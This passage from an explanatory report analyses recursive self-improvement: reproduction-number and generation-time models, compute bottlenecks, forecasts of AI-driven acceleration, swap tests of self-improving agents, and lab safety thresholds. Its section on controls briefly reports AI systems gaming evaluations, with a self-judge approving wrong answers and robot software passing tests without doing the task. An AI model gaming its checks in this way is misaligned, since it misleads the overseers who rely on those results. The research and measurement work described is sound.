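A loop strength above 1 means that progress would keep accelerating without extra outside inputs, but the number has no unit of time. Two laboratories could both have a loop strength of 1.5, while one needs a month to turn a better model into better research and the other needs two years. The faster laboratory would complete 24 rounds of improvement in the time the slower one took to complete one. Loop strength also describes a single moment, and the loop may weaken before it produces much progress.

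### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev puts time into the calculation. His model begins with a "recursive reproduction number", which resembles the number epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects:

R = χa / σ

The gain, a, is the percentage by which research productivity would rise for each 1 per cent improvement in AI's research capability if the laboratory could use all of the benefit. The fraction χ (chi) is the share of this benefit that gets through the development pipeline. Some is lost when AI's work fails evaluation, waits for a reviewer or never gets into the next model. The hardening, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which productivity falls for each 1 per cent improvement because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

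If a is 3, the surviving fraction of the benefit, χ, is 0.5 and σ is 1, then R is 1.5 and improvements amplify one another. If the laboratory then produces more AI-written experiments than its staff can check, and χ falls to 0.3, R drops to 0.9 even though the models are as good as before. χ doesn't measure autonomy, because a laboratory with many staff can have a high χ if they check and integrate AI's work efficiently, and a highly autonomous system has a low χ if most of its results are useless.

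R is the same quantity as loop strength, with σ in place of β and χa in place of λuc. Burtsev's main addition is the delay, τ (tau), between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity.

### How delay limits the speed

A lucky discovery might put a laboratory 1 per cent ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If R is below 1, this lead shrinks over time. If R is 1.5, the lead can grow to at most 1.5 per cent after one cycle and 2.25 per cent after two. Burtsev shows that, however fast the research goes, the growth rate of the lead can't exceed:

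ln R / τ

With R at 1.5 and a cycle of six months, the limit is ln 1.5 / 0.5, or 0.81 a year, so the gain takes at least about ten months to double. Adding staff and chips doesn't raise this limit unless it also shortens the cycle or raises R.

The lead would grow much more slowly than the limit at close to today's pace. If σ is 0.5, Burtsev's equation gives the lead a doubling time of 3.5 years when algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, and 2.2 years when it grows tenfold. Shortening the cycle from six months to three would make little difference at the slower pace, reducing the doubling time from 3.5 years to about 3. Delay becomes the main constraint only once research is very fast.

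A laboratory could therefore be above the threshold for a year or two with little visible effect. Its capability would still be growing threefold a year, and the extra growth from the loop would be hard to distinguish from noise.

### Fast below the threshold, slow above it

Burtsev illustrates this with simulations of how long AI takes to reach two milestones. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) means much better performance on those tasks. The simulations differ only in the gain, a. The peak values of R in the table follow from his formulas.

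| Gain | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 0.5, R never comes close to 1, but feedback still brings ASI forward by 22 years. With a gain of 3, R exceeds 1 by no more than 6 per cent and falls below it again well before AGI. This burst could easily go unnoticed, but it leaves AI permanently ahead of where it would have been. With a gain of 6, R is 1.5 from the start, but AGI is still more than eight years away.

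Progress can also be fast with no feedback. If we make baseline research productivity ten times higher in the first row, AGI arrives in 2.4 years, sooner than with the strongest loop in the table. But ASI then takes another 7.2 years, compared with less than six months for the strongest loop. Reaching AGI quickly would therefore be poor evidence of a strong loop, and a very short gap between AGI and ASI would be better evidence.

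These dates are not forecasts, and Burtsev doesn't present them as forecasts. No one has directly estimated the gain, the surviving fraction or the hardening. Burtsev chose a baseline that reaches AGI in 2050 because that is roughly when surveyed experts expect it, but some of those experts presumably assumed that AI would help with research. Adding feedback to the baseline may therefore count that help twice.

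### Laboratories that learn from one another

AI companies hire one another's staff, read the same papers and reuse the same software. An improvement at one company can therefore speed up research at another, which may later produce something useful to the first. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can cross the threshold together even if none of them could alone.

Suppose three similar laboratories each have an R of 0.6 from their own work, and each gets another 0.25 from each of its two competitors. If all three improve by the same small amount, the combined effect on each is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 1.1. The three laboratories therefore accelerate together, although each would slow down if it were cut off from the others.

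In Burtsev's simulations, an open group of this kind took 2.8 years to get from AGI to ASI. Three secretive laboratories took 6.1 years, even though they put in more effort, had shorter cycles and included one that was exactly at the threshold on its own. The result depends on how much he assumed the open laboratories would learn from one another, and he chose the values only for illustration.

This possibility complicates any measurement made inside one company, because a competitor's published idea is an outside input to that company's loop but part of the industry's loop. A study like METR's at Anthropic could correctly find that a company's own loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration, even though the industry's loop is strong enough. Burtsev lists the transfer of improvements between organisations among the things researchers still need to measure.

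### What ends an acceleration

In Burtsev's model, an acceleration ends because the remaining improvements get harder. As AI approaches the limit of current methods, hardening increases without bound and R falls towards zero. A new architecture or training method could raise the limit and start another acceleration, so progress might come in bursts separated by slower periods.

Cunningham and colleagues get similar bursts, which they call "growth spurts", when AI can improve only one of an algorithm's two parts. The other part then comes to account for most of the resources the algorithm uses.

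The table applies their condition to a loop that starts with a strength of 2, well above anything in the current estimates. It assumes that β is 0.5 and that nobody improves the other part.

| Share of the cost that AI can reduce | Largest possible gain in efficiency | Gain by the time acceleration ends |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2-fold | None, because progress never accelerates |
| 80 per cent | 5-fold | 1.7-fold |
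| 90 per cent | 10-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 99 per cent | 100-fold | 25-fold |

In the last three rows, acceleration ends when the part AI can't improve makes up a quarter to a third of the remaining cost. Efficiency keeps rising after that, but more and more slowly. Even a strong loop can therefore produce a large acceleration only if AI can improve nearly all of the process, or people improve the rest fast enough to keep up.

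Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as in making models run more efficiently. They expect less help with new architectures, which researchers can test properly only with expensive training runs. This could be a serious limitation, because most of the efficiency gain since 2012 that Gundlach and colleagues found came from one architecture, the transformer. If the next large gain also has to come from a new architecture, faster work on everything else may not bring it much closer.

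A low ceiling, such as a chip's maximum speed, can end an acceleration even when AI is good at every part of the work. Ceilings matter less for parts that have already improved by several orders of magnitude and show no sign of levelling off.

AI may also learn to do the work that was slowing its progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that better technology both yields more AI research per chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. More research per chip helps little by itself because the tasks are complements, so doing more of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Progress then depends heavily on how fast the human-only share shrinks. But the model covers only whether AI can replace human thinking, and leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

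### Whether researchers can make up for scarce chips

A software loop on a fixed stock of chips would produce a growing number of AI researchers, all competing for the same computing power to test their ideas. They might make up for the shortage by designing better experiments, or they might spend most of their time waiting for access to the chips.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory increases its computing power per researcher when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and adding researchers can raise total effort without limit even with no more chips. Below 1, they are complements, and the number of chips limits total effort however many researchers the laboratory adds.

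The next table shows how much research effort rises when a laboratory adds researchers but no chips. It uses the standard formula, with the two inputs equally important at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 35-fold | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 1.98-fold | 2-fold |
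| 0 | No rise | No rise | No rise |

Cunningham and colleagues cite only one study of this question at leading AI laboratories, and its two estimates are close to the top and bottom rows. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that time, chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more computing power per employee. A simple interpretation of the data gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means computing power and researchers are strong substitutes.

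But laboratories also needed more computing power because their models had grown. A company that trains a model ten times larger may need experiments ten times larger to learn anything relevant to it. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using as the input the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the scale of its best models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing power became cheaper. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make researchers and large experiments perfect complements.

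The estimates have opposite implications for the loop. If the inputs are substitutes, a loop in which AI does all the thinking can sustain itself when the return to research is above 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If the inputs are complements, it can sustain itself only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

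Choosing between the estimates is difficult. The simple version uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for model size should not have changed the result, yet doing so changed it completely. Both versions also assume that every laboratory's research compute was always one third of its training compute, a ratio based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second version because it means the number of large experiments a laboratory could run never changed.

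The ratio is also doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which suggests that experiments used far more than training did. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same for every year and company, but a change in the ratio over the decade could distort both estimates.

Laboratories may get around a shortage of chips by running smaller experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale gives the same answer, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the compute for one full-scale experiment. This would be a one-time increase in useful experiments, which in Whitfill and Wu's model doesn't change whether the loop can sustain itself. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Small experiments can also understate an improvement, as with the transformer,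 whose advantage was much smaller in small models than in large ones.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson considered the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a model from scratch. They concluded that workarounds could still allow a runaway loop. These bottlenecks may not prevent an acceleration, but together they are a good reason to expect a slower one than loop strength alone would suggest.

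### A forecast driven by the initial jump and the return

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, contains one of the best-known forecasts of how fast a software loop could go. They give a probability of about 60 per cent that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that they would compress more than ten years. A "year of progress" here means the total progress of a recent year, including the part that came from more computing power, so software improvements would have to make up for that part too.

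The model has four main parameters: how much software progress speeds up when AI takes over the research, the return to research, the distance to the limits of software, and how much is lost when many AI researchers work in parallel. A simple calculation shows how the first three interact. Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year before automation, and automation immediately makes progress five times as fast. With a fixed stock of chips, AI labour then grows in proportion to efficiency.

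| Assumption | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time for a billionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace continues | 6.3 years | 19 years |
| Five times as fast, return of 1 | 1.3 years | 3.8 years |
| Five times as fast, return of 1.2 | 0.9 years | 1.6 years |
| Five times as fast, return of 2 | 0.5 years | 0.6 years |

The last two rows use a λ of 0.6. For a thousandfold gain, the initial jump saves five years, and the acceleration that follows saves less than one. The return matters much more for a billionfold gain, which is possible only if software can improve that far. The speed of the early years therefore depends mainly on the initial jump, while the eventual size of the explosion depends mainly on the return and the distance to the limits.

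That distance is the weakest of these numbers. Davidson said in a comment that it came from asking various people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. He agreed it was fair to call the range too narrow, and that a wider one would give more weight to very dramatic explosions. The authors also call the whole model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in its specific numbers.

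The last row of the table is also unrealistic near its end, when efficiency would double about every two hours, far faster than any laboratory could train and test a new model.

### Ord's generation time

Toby Ord's analysis in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* centres on how long a round of research takes. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, by analogy with the time between parents and children. It is much the same as Burtsev's delay.

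Suppose each round of a loop adds the square of current capability. Starting at 1, capability rises to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. If each round takes six months, these gains take two years, and capability remains finite on every later date. The corresponding continuous equation reaches infinity after six months.

Each round in this example takes six months, but the doubling time falls from six months in the first round to about one month in the fourth because each round produces a bigger improvement. A shorter doubling time could also result from faster rounds, so laboratories should record both how long each round takes and how much it achieves.

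Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Halving it every generation would be fast enough, but shrinking it to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its original length, and so on, would not. He thinks it very unlikely that laboratories could shorten the generation time without limit, so he expects even a successful explosion to be faster than exponential only until the generation time stops shrinking.

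The speed in Ord's analysis therefore depends mainly on how far it assumes the generation time can fall. That limit depends on the kind of improvement. An AI system could change the software tools around a model much faster than it could train a new model. Forethought notes that the delay is shorter for software than for chip production, where an improvement may require a new factory.

Ord's mathematics doesn't give a date or rule out a very fast explosion. A laboratory with a fixed one-month cycle could still change enormously in a year if each cycle brought a large enough gain. In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord told Rob Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, stressing the word "probably".

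### Extrapolating uplift minus one

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts specific dates. The group used to rely mainly on METR's time horizon, but it was never clear what horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers. A commenter on the group's *Q1 2026 timelines update* called a solid trend in coding uplift a significantly better guide. The group adopted that method in August 2026.

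It extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. If uplift goes from 1.5 to 2, the extra output due to AI doubles from 50 per cent to 100 per cent. The target is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026.

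The speed depends mainly on the assumed five-month doubling time, and the evidence for it is thin. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months. The group adjusted this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then chose five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. The surveys also differed, since the earlier figure was a median among the 30 heaviest Claude Code users and the later one was a geometric mean.

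Subtracting one magnifies errors near the start of the trend. If the earlier uplift was 1.1 instead of 1.25, uplift minus one rose thirtyfold instead of twelvefold. The projection also depends on current uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the central estimate for new developers in METR's second trial, as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04, uplift would take nearly four years to reach 20 at the same doubling time.

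Methods based on revenue and on METR's horizons gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. But the forecasters chose many of the parameters by judgement, and they concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. As a separate check, they compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress had been about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario.

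The August update also changed how the model simulates the period after the Automated Coder arrives. The model previously applied software improvements without simulating the training run needed to put them into a new AI. Including that run made very fast takeoffs less likely, as Burtsev's delay and Ord's generation time would suggest. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also gave a 25 per cent chance that unknown sequential steps would make the next stage take at least six months. All of the group's dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

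On 10 November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier, but put the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent. He wondered why people were so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's capability chart, and warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the predicted dates a lot. In Kokotajlo's simple calculation, each extra month in the doubling time delays the Automated Coder by about four months.

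## Testing an improved improver directly

Surveys and trends give only indirect evidence of how much one improvement helps produce the next. Researchers can measure this directly in small AI systems that rewrite their own code. They give two versions of the improver (the program that makes the changes) the same system to work on and the same budget, then compare the gains. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this a swap test. It shows whether work on how improvements are made, which Engelbart called C activity, has produced a better improver.

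### Why the system's own record is not enough

In an invented example, a coding agent gains 10 points on a benchmark in its first round of self-improvement and 7.5 points in its second. The second round started from a better agent, which had fewer easy gains left, so the smaller gain does not show that the improver got worse. A swap test measures the two combinations that the ordinary run leaves out, the old improver working on the new agent and the new improver working on the old agent.

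| | Gain from the original agent | Gain from the improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original improver | 10 points | 5 points |
| Updated improver | 15 points | 7.5 points |

The updated improver gains 1.5 times as much as the original improver from either agent, but the improved agent is twice as hard to improve, so progress slows. The ordinary run shows only the gains of 10 and 7.5. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if each version of a system always comes with its own improver, no number of ordinary runs can separate the two effects.

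The two improvers must start from identical files, because systems with equal scores can differ in how much they can be improved. In an example from the same paper, two systems both score zero, but any improver would raise one's score by 0.1 and the other's by 0.8. If we tested the old improver only on the first system and the new one only on the second, the new one would look eight times better even if they were equally good.

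Researchers more often compare a run in which the improver can change with a run in which they freeze it. This tests whether letting the improver change leads to better results over a whole run. After a few rounds, however, the two improvers are working on different agents, so the comparison doesn't show which improver would do better with the same agent.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and found 26 that described their own system that way and claimed a better improver. Only four ran a swap test with identical starting files and a matched budget. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one.

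### Controls

The two improvers need equal computing power, not equal numbers of attempts. If each attempt by the new improver uses three times as much compute, the old one should get three attempts for every one by the new improver. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting the gain against evaluation calls, tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and compute. It also helps to compare the result with a simpler use of the same amount of compute, such as having the original agent try each problem more times. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study in which automatic redesign of an agent's software did not consistently beat simpler methods of this kind.

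The final test should use tasks that played no part in choosing the changes. Suppose chance moves a benchmark score up or down by about 5 points (one standard deviation), and an improver proposes 99 changes that do nothing. According to a formula from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the system would accept about four of them as improvements, and its score would appear to rise by about 13 points. On new tasks, the average gain would be zero. An improver that merely proposes more changes gets a larger false gain, so without new tasks it can be mistaken for a better improver.

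Real systems also lose much of their apparent gain on new tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding system from 2026, raised its score from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on the tasks that guided its development. On two other sets of coding problems, the resulting agent gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points.

New tasks don't help if the grader still makes the same mistakes. In one experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, a model's own judge passed 72 per cent of the model's answers at first and 94 per cent later, while the true accuracy stayed at 20 per cent. Judges built on other companies' models accepted many of the same wrong answers. In another experiment, a robot's software kept passing tests over 123 rounds without ever completing the target task. It had learned to stop exactly on the boundary that the test counted as success.

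Finally, the whole process needs several independent runs, since one lucky early change can affect everything that follows. Only 20 of the 90 self-described recursive systems in the audit had two or more complete runs with independent tests of the results, probably in large part because each run can be expensive.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) ran an early swap test. Their seed improver was a short program that prompted GPT-4 for several better versions of a piece of code and returned the one with the highest score. They had this program improve its own code, then had each new version do the same. They did not consider this full recursive self-improvement because GPT-4 itself never changed.

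They rated each improver by the average score of the solutions it produced. An improver that turns solutions scoring 40 and 60 per cent into solutions scoring 60 and 70 per cent would be rated 65 per cent. They developed the improvers on a puzzle about finding a hidden rule in noisy data, and tested them on new instances of the puzzle. Over five runs, average ratings rose with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

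Zelikman and colleagues then compared one of the better improvers with the seed improver on five other tasks, giving both the same starting solutions.

| Task | Starting score | With the seed improver | With the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (3SAT) | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Dividing a network (maxcut) | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| The original puzzle without noise | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |
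| Comparing grids of text | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |

The improved version won every time, but no single factor describes how much better it was. Its gain was 1.3 times the seed's on the network task and 32 times on the text grids, where the seed gained only 0.4 points. When the old improver hardly works, the difference in points is more informative than the ratio. The improver tested was also hand-picked, so a typical one might do less well.

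An improver that is better at improving other programs may be no better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues give this as one reason progress within a run may not be steady.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the same agent solves coding problems and rewrites its own code. The system started with a simple agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 80 rounds, it picked an agent from an archive, and that agent studied its own test results and changed its code. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code. The first agent solved 20 per cent of the problems in a subset of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

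Some of this may reflect extra computing power, because the agents learned to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. But the gains carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and the best agent solved 59.5 per cent. These results show that the best agent was better at coding, but not that it was better at improving agents.

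Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a version of their system in which the first agent made all the changes. Its scores rose early on, but the gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. Updating the improver therefore seems to have helped over the run as a whole. They could have measured how much better the improver had become by giving the first and last agents the same code to improve, with the same budget.

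The system favours agents with high scores when it chooses which one to modify next, on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving its own code. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) relies on this assumption even more heavily, always using the agent with the best combination of score, cost and speed for the next round.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that the best-performing agent is also the best ancestor, and found that it need not be. They proposed a measure called clade-metaproductivity, the expected score of the best agent in a clade (an ancestor and all its descendants) by the end of the search.

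Nobody knows that score in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling the test results so far from an agent and its descendants. In this invented example, two agents have two children each.

| | Own result | First child | Second child | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 27 of 60 | 45 per cent |
| Agent B | 24 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 50 per cent |

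A is the better coder, but B has produced better descendants, so B looks like the more promising parent.

After the searches finished, Wang and colleagues checked how well different measures predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. They left out test results that would have made the prediction circular.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation on SWE-bench | Correlation on Polyglot |
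|---|---|---|
| Score, as the Darwin Gödel Machine uses it | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Score, as the Self-Improving Coding Agent uses it | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Pooled results of the clade | 0.778 | 0.626 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a measure accounts for. An agent's own performance accounts for 8 to 20 per cent, while the pooled results account for 61 and 39 per cent. These figures give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without that weighting, the advantage of pooling is much smaller on SWE-bench (a correlation of 0.512 against 0.444) but larger on Polyglot.

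The practical advantage is less certain. Starting from 40 per cent on 60 SWE-bench problems, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 per cent (34 problems), the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 per cent (32) and the Self-Improving Coding Agent 50.0 per cent (30). These scores are too close for a confident ranking. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's advantage in processor time is clearer. It used less than half as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because it could run many steps at once.

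The mismatch between performance and potential may depend on the kind of work. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports that on coding tasks, the usual signals for choosing between versions were right more than 55 per cent of the time about which one would improve further, but that on general tasks they were right less often than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Clade-metaproductivity is useful for guiding a search, but it does not isolate an agent's skill as an improver. Descendants inherit their ancestor's code as well as its way of making changes, so a productive ancestor may just have been a good starting point. An agent with many descendants also has more chances to produce one with a high score.

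### Gain in a set number of steps

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated the two roles within a program they call a hyperagent. Its task agent does the job, and its meta agent can rewrite both the task agent and itself. To measure the meta agent's ability, they froze it, let it produce up to k new task agents, chose the best one on validation tasks, and measured its gain on unseen test tasks. They call this gain improvement@k, or imp@k.

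If a task agent starts at 0.20 and the old meta agent gets it to 0.30 in 50 attempts, the old meta agent's imp@50 is 0.10. If the new meta agent gets it to 0.45 from the same start, its imp@50 is 0.25, which is 0.15 higher.

The result can depend on the choice of k. Suppose the new meta agent gains 0.20 in ten attempts and the old one gains 0.05, but both gain 0.30 in 200. The new one is four times as good by imp@10 and no better by imp@200. A laboratory that needs results quickly would care about imp@10, while one looking for the best possible agent would care about imp@200.

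Zhang, Zhao and colleagues developed hyperagents on two jobs, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for training robots. They then had the meta agents improve a grader of olympiad mathematics solutions, a job none of them had seen. At first they transferred the task agent along with the meta agent, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng pointed out in October 2026 that this was not a clean swap test. A revision dated 3 November reports the effect of each part, with five runs per method.

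| What came from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The transferred meta agent accounts for nearly all the gain, so this is one of the clearest demonstrations of a better improver. The meta agents had learned, among other things, to record the results of earlier changes and keep notes on what to try next.

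The size of the gain is misleading, however, because the original task agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. Part of the gain came from fixing the format, which is weak evidence of a meta agent's ability to improve a grader that already works. The wide interval for the task agent alone also means that it helped a lot in at least one run.

The advantage nearly disappeared in a longer experiment that let the meta agents keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience scored 0.640 and those without it scored 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience helped at first, but there is little evidence that it improved their final scores.

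### Later swap tests

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison. The researchers made two copies of a system that had already been improved once. They improved one copy with the original improver and the other with an updated version, using the same budget and the same hidden test tasks. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, or 47 per cent more. This comparison avoids the problem of starting from zero, but it covers only one system.

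Another system, AIDE², produced no such gain. Its developers compared an agent the system had discovered with one people had designed, using each as the improver in three runs from the same start. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive. Reports like this are rare. In the audit, 22 of the 23 papers that claimed a better improver and made any relevant comparison favoured the new method. Unsuccessful tests may often go unpublished, so the average published gain is probably too high.

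### From a better improver to faster progress

A swap test deliberately starts both improvers from the same place, so it doesn't measure how much harder improvement gets as the system advances, which also affects the speed of progress. In the first table, the improver became 1.5 times as good while the work became twice as hard, so progress fell to three-quarters of its earlier pace. To measure both effects, researchers would have to fill in all four cells of that table.

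Even a complete table covers only one step. Showing that the gains compound would require repeating the test over several generations of improvers. If four successive improvers gained 4, 5, 7 and 10 points from the same start with the same resources, each would beat the previous one by a wider margin. If they gained 4, 7, 8 and 8, the improver would have stopped getting better. In MetaRSI, updating the improver makes the gains level off later and at a higher point, but they still level off. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues likewise say that their experiments don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

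Most of these systems also leave the underlying model unchanged and improve the instructions, tools and procedures around it, and the gains from that may have a limit. An AI company's feedback loop depends mainly on training better models, which takes much longer and costs far more. Its researchers also work on problems whose results are harder to score than programming exercises. The published tests therefore show that we can measure improvement of an improver, but we can't use their percentages to estimate how fast a company's research is accelerating.

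### The same test in a laboratory

In a laboratory, the improver is a research team together with its AI model. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial in which some researchers use the newest model and others use an earlier one. This trial would become a swap test if every team worked on the same unsolved research problems with the same starting code, chips and time.

The test should measure something the laboratory wants, such as a reduction in the compute needed to train a model to a given standard. Graders who don't know which model a team used could check the improvements in a larger training run, since some gains appear only in small runs. The test shouldn't use problems from last year's research, because the newer model might have seen the answers in training.

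Suppose the newer model is two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its teams make 20 per cent more progress. The published threshold is a rise in research effort of about 15 per cent per point, so comparing the result with it requires λ, the exponent that converts effort into progress. If λ is 1, effort rose by about 10 per cent per point, which is below the threshold, but if λ is 0.5, it rose by 20 per cent per point, which is above it. Varying the staff and chips per team in the same trial would provide an estimate of λ.

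Such a trial would need roughly 100 teams with each model to detect a 20 per cent difference reliably, if teams' results typically vary by half of the average. Fewer teams would be needed if each worked on several problems and alternated between the models. The laboratory could also run AI agents hundreds of times without people, at much lower cost, but those runs would not measure what the newer model adds to its researchers' work.

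The nearest published example is a system called MASS, whose developers tested an original model and its successor as improvers on the same tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the successor did better. But AI judges scored much of the work, and one of those judges was the model that had written the practice tasks. MASS also made no clear gains on two benchmarks that check answers by running code.

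## Thresholds laboratories use to declare an acceleration

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that name the capabilities at which they would take stronger precautions. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include the ability to speed up AI research. To apply such a threshold, a company has to estimate how fast AI is progressing, choose a baseline for comparison, and estimate how much of any change is due to AI.

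### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

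Under the second test, Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

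Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, equal to three years of growth at its usual rate.

Doubling researchers' productivity would fall far short of doubling the pace of progress. If λ, the exponent that converts research effort into progress, is 0.5, doubling research effort speeds up algorithmic progress by 41 per cent and overall progress by only 21 per cent. At the same λ, tripling the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would take nine times the effort. The February version of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean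 doubling either productivity or the pace of progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the pace of progress in capabilities.

The baseline matters just as much. On Epoch's index, the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, probably because of a new training method. Doubling the earlier rate requires 16.6 points a year, while doubling the later one requires 31. A company that compares new progress with the fastest earlier period will not mistake another speedup like the one in 2024 for the effect of automation.

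The company must also decide when AI's help became significant. Suppose progress ran at 10 points a year without AI, rose to 13 with some AI help, and then reached 20. The latest pace is double the first but only about 1.5 times the second. A company that wrongly treats the second period as free of AI help will miss the doubling.

In July Anthropic also decided that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much, because the overall pace might stay constant. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but if the slowdown came from a temporary shortage of chips, progress could jump as soon as the shortage ended. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

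### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

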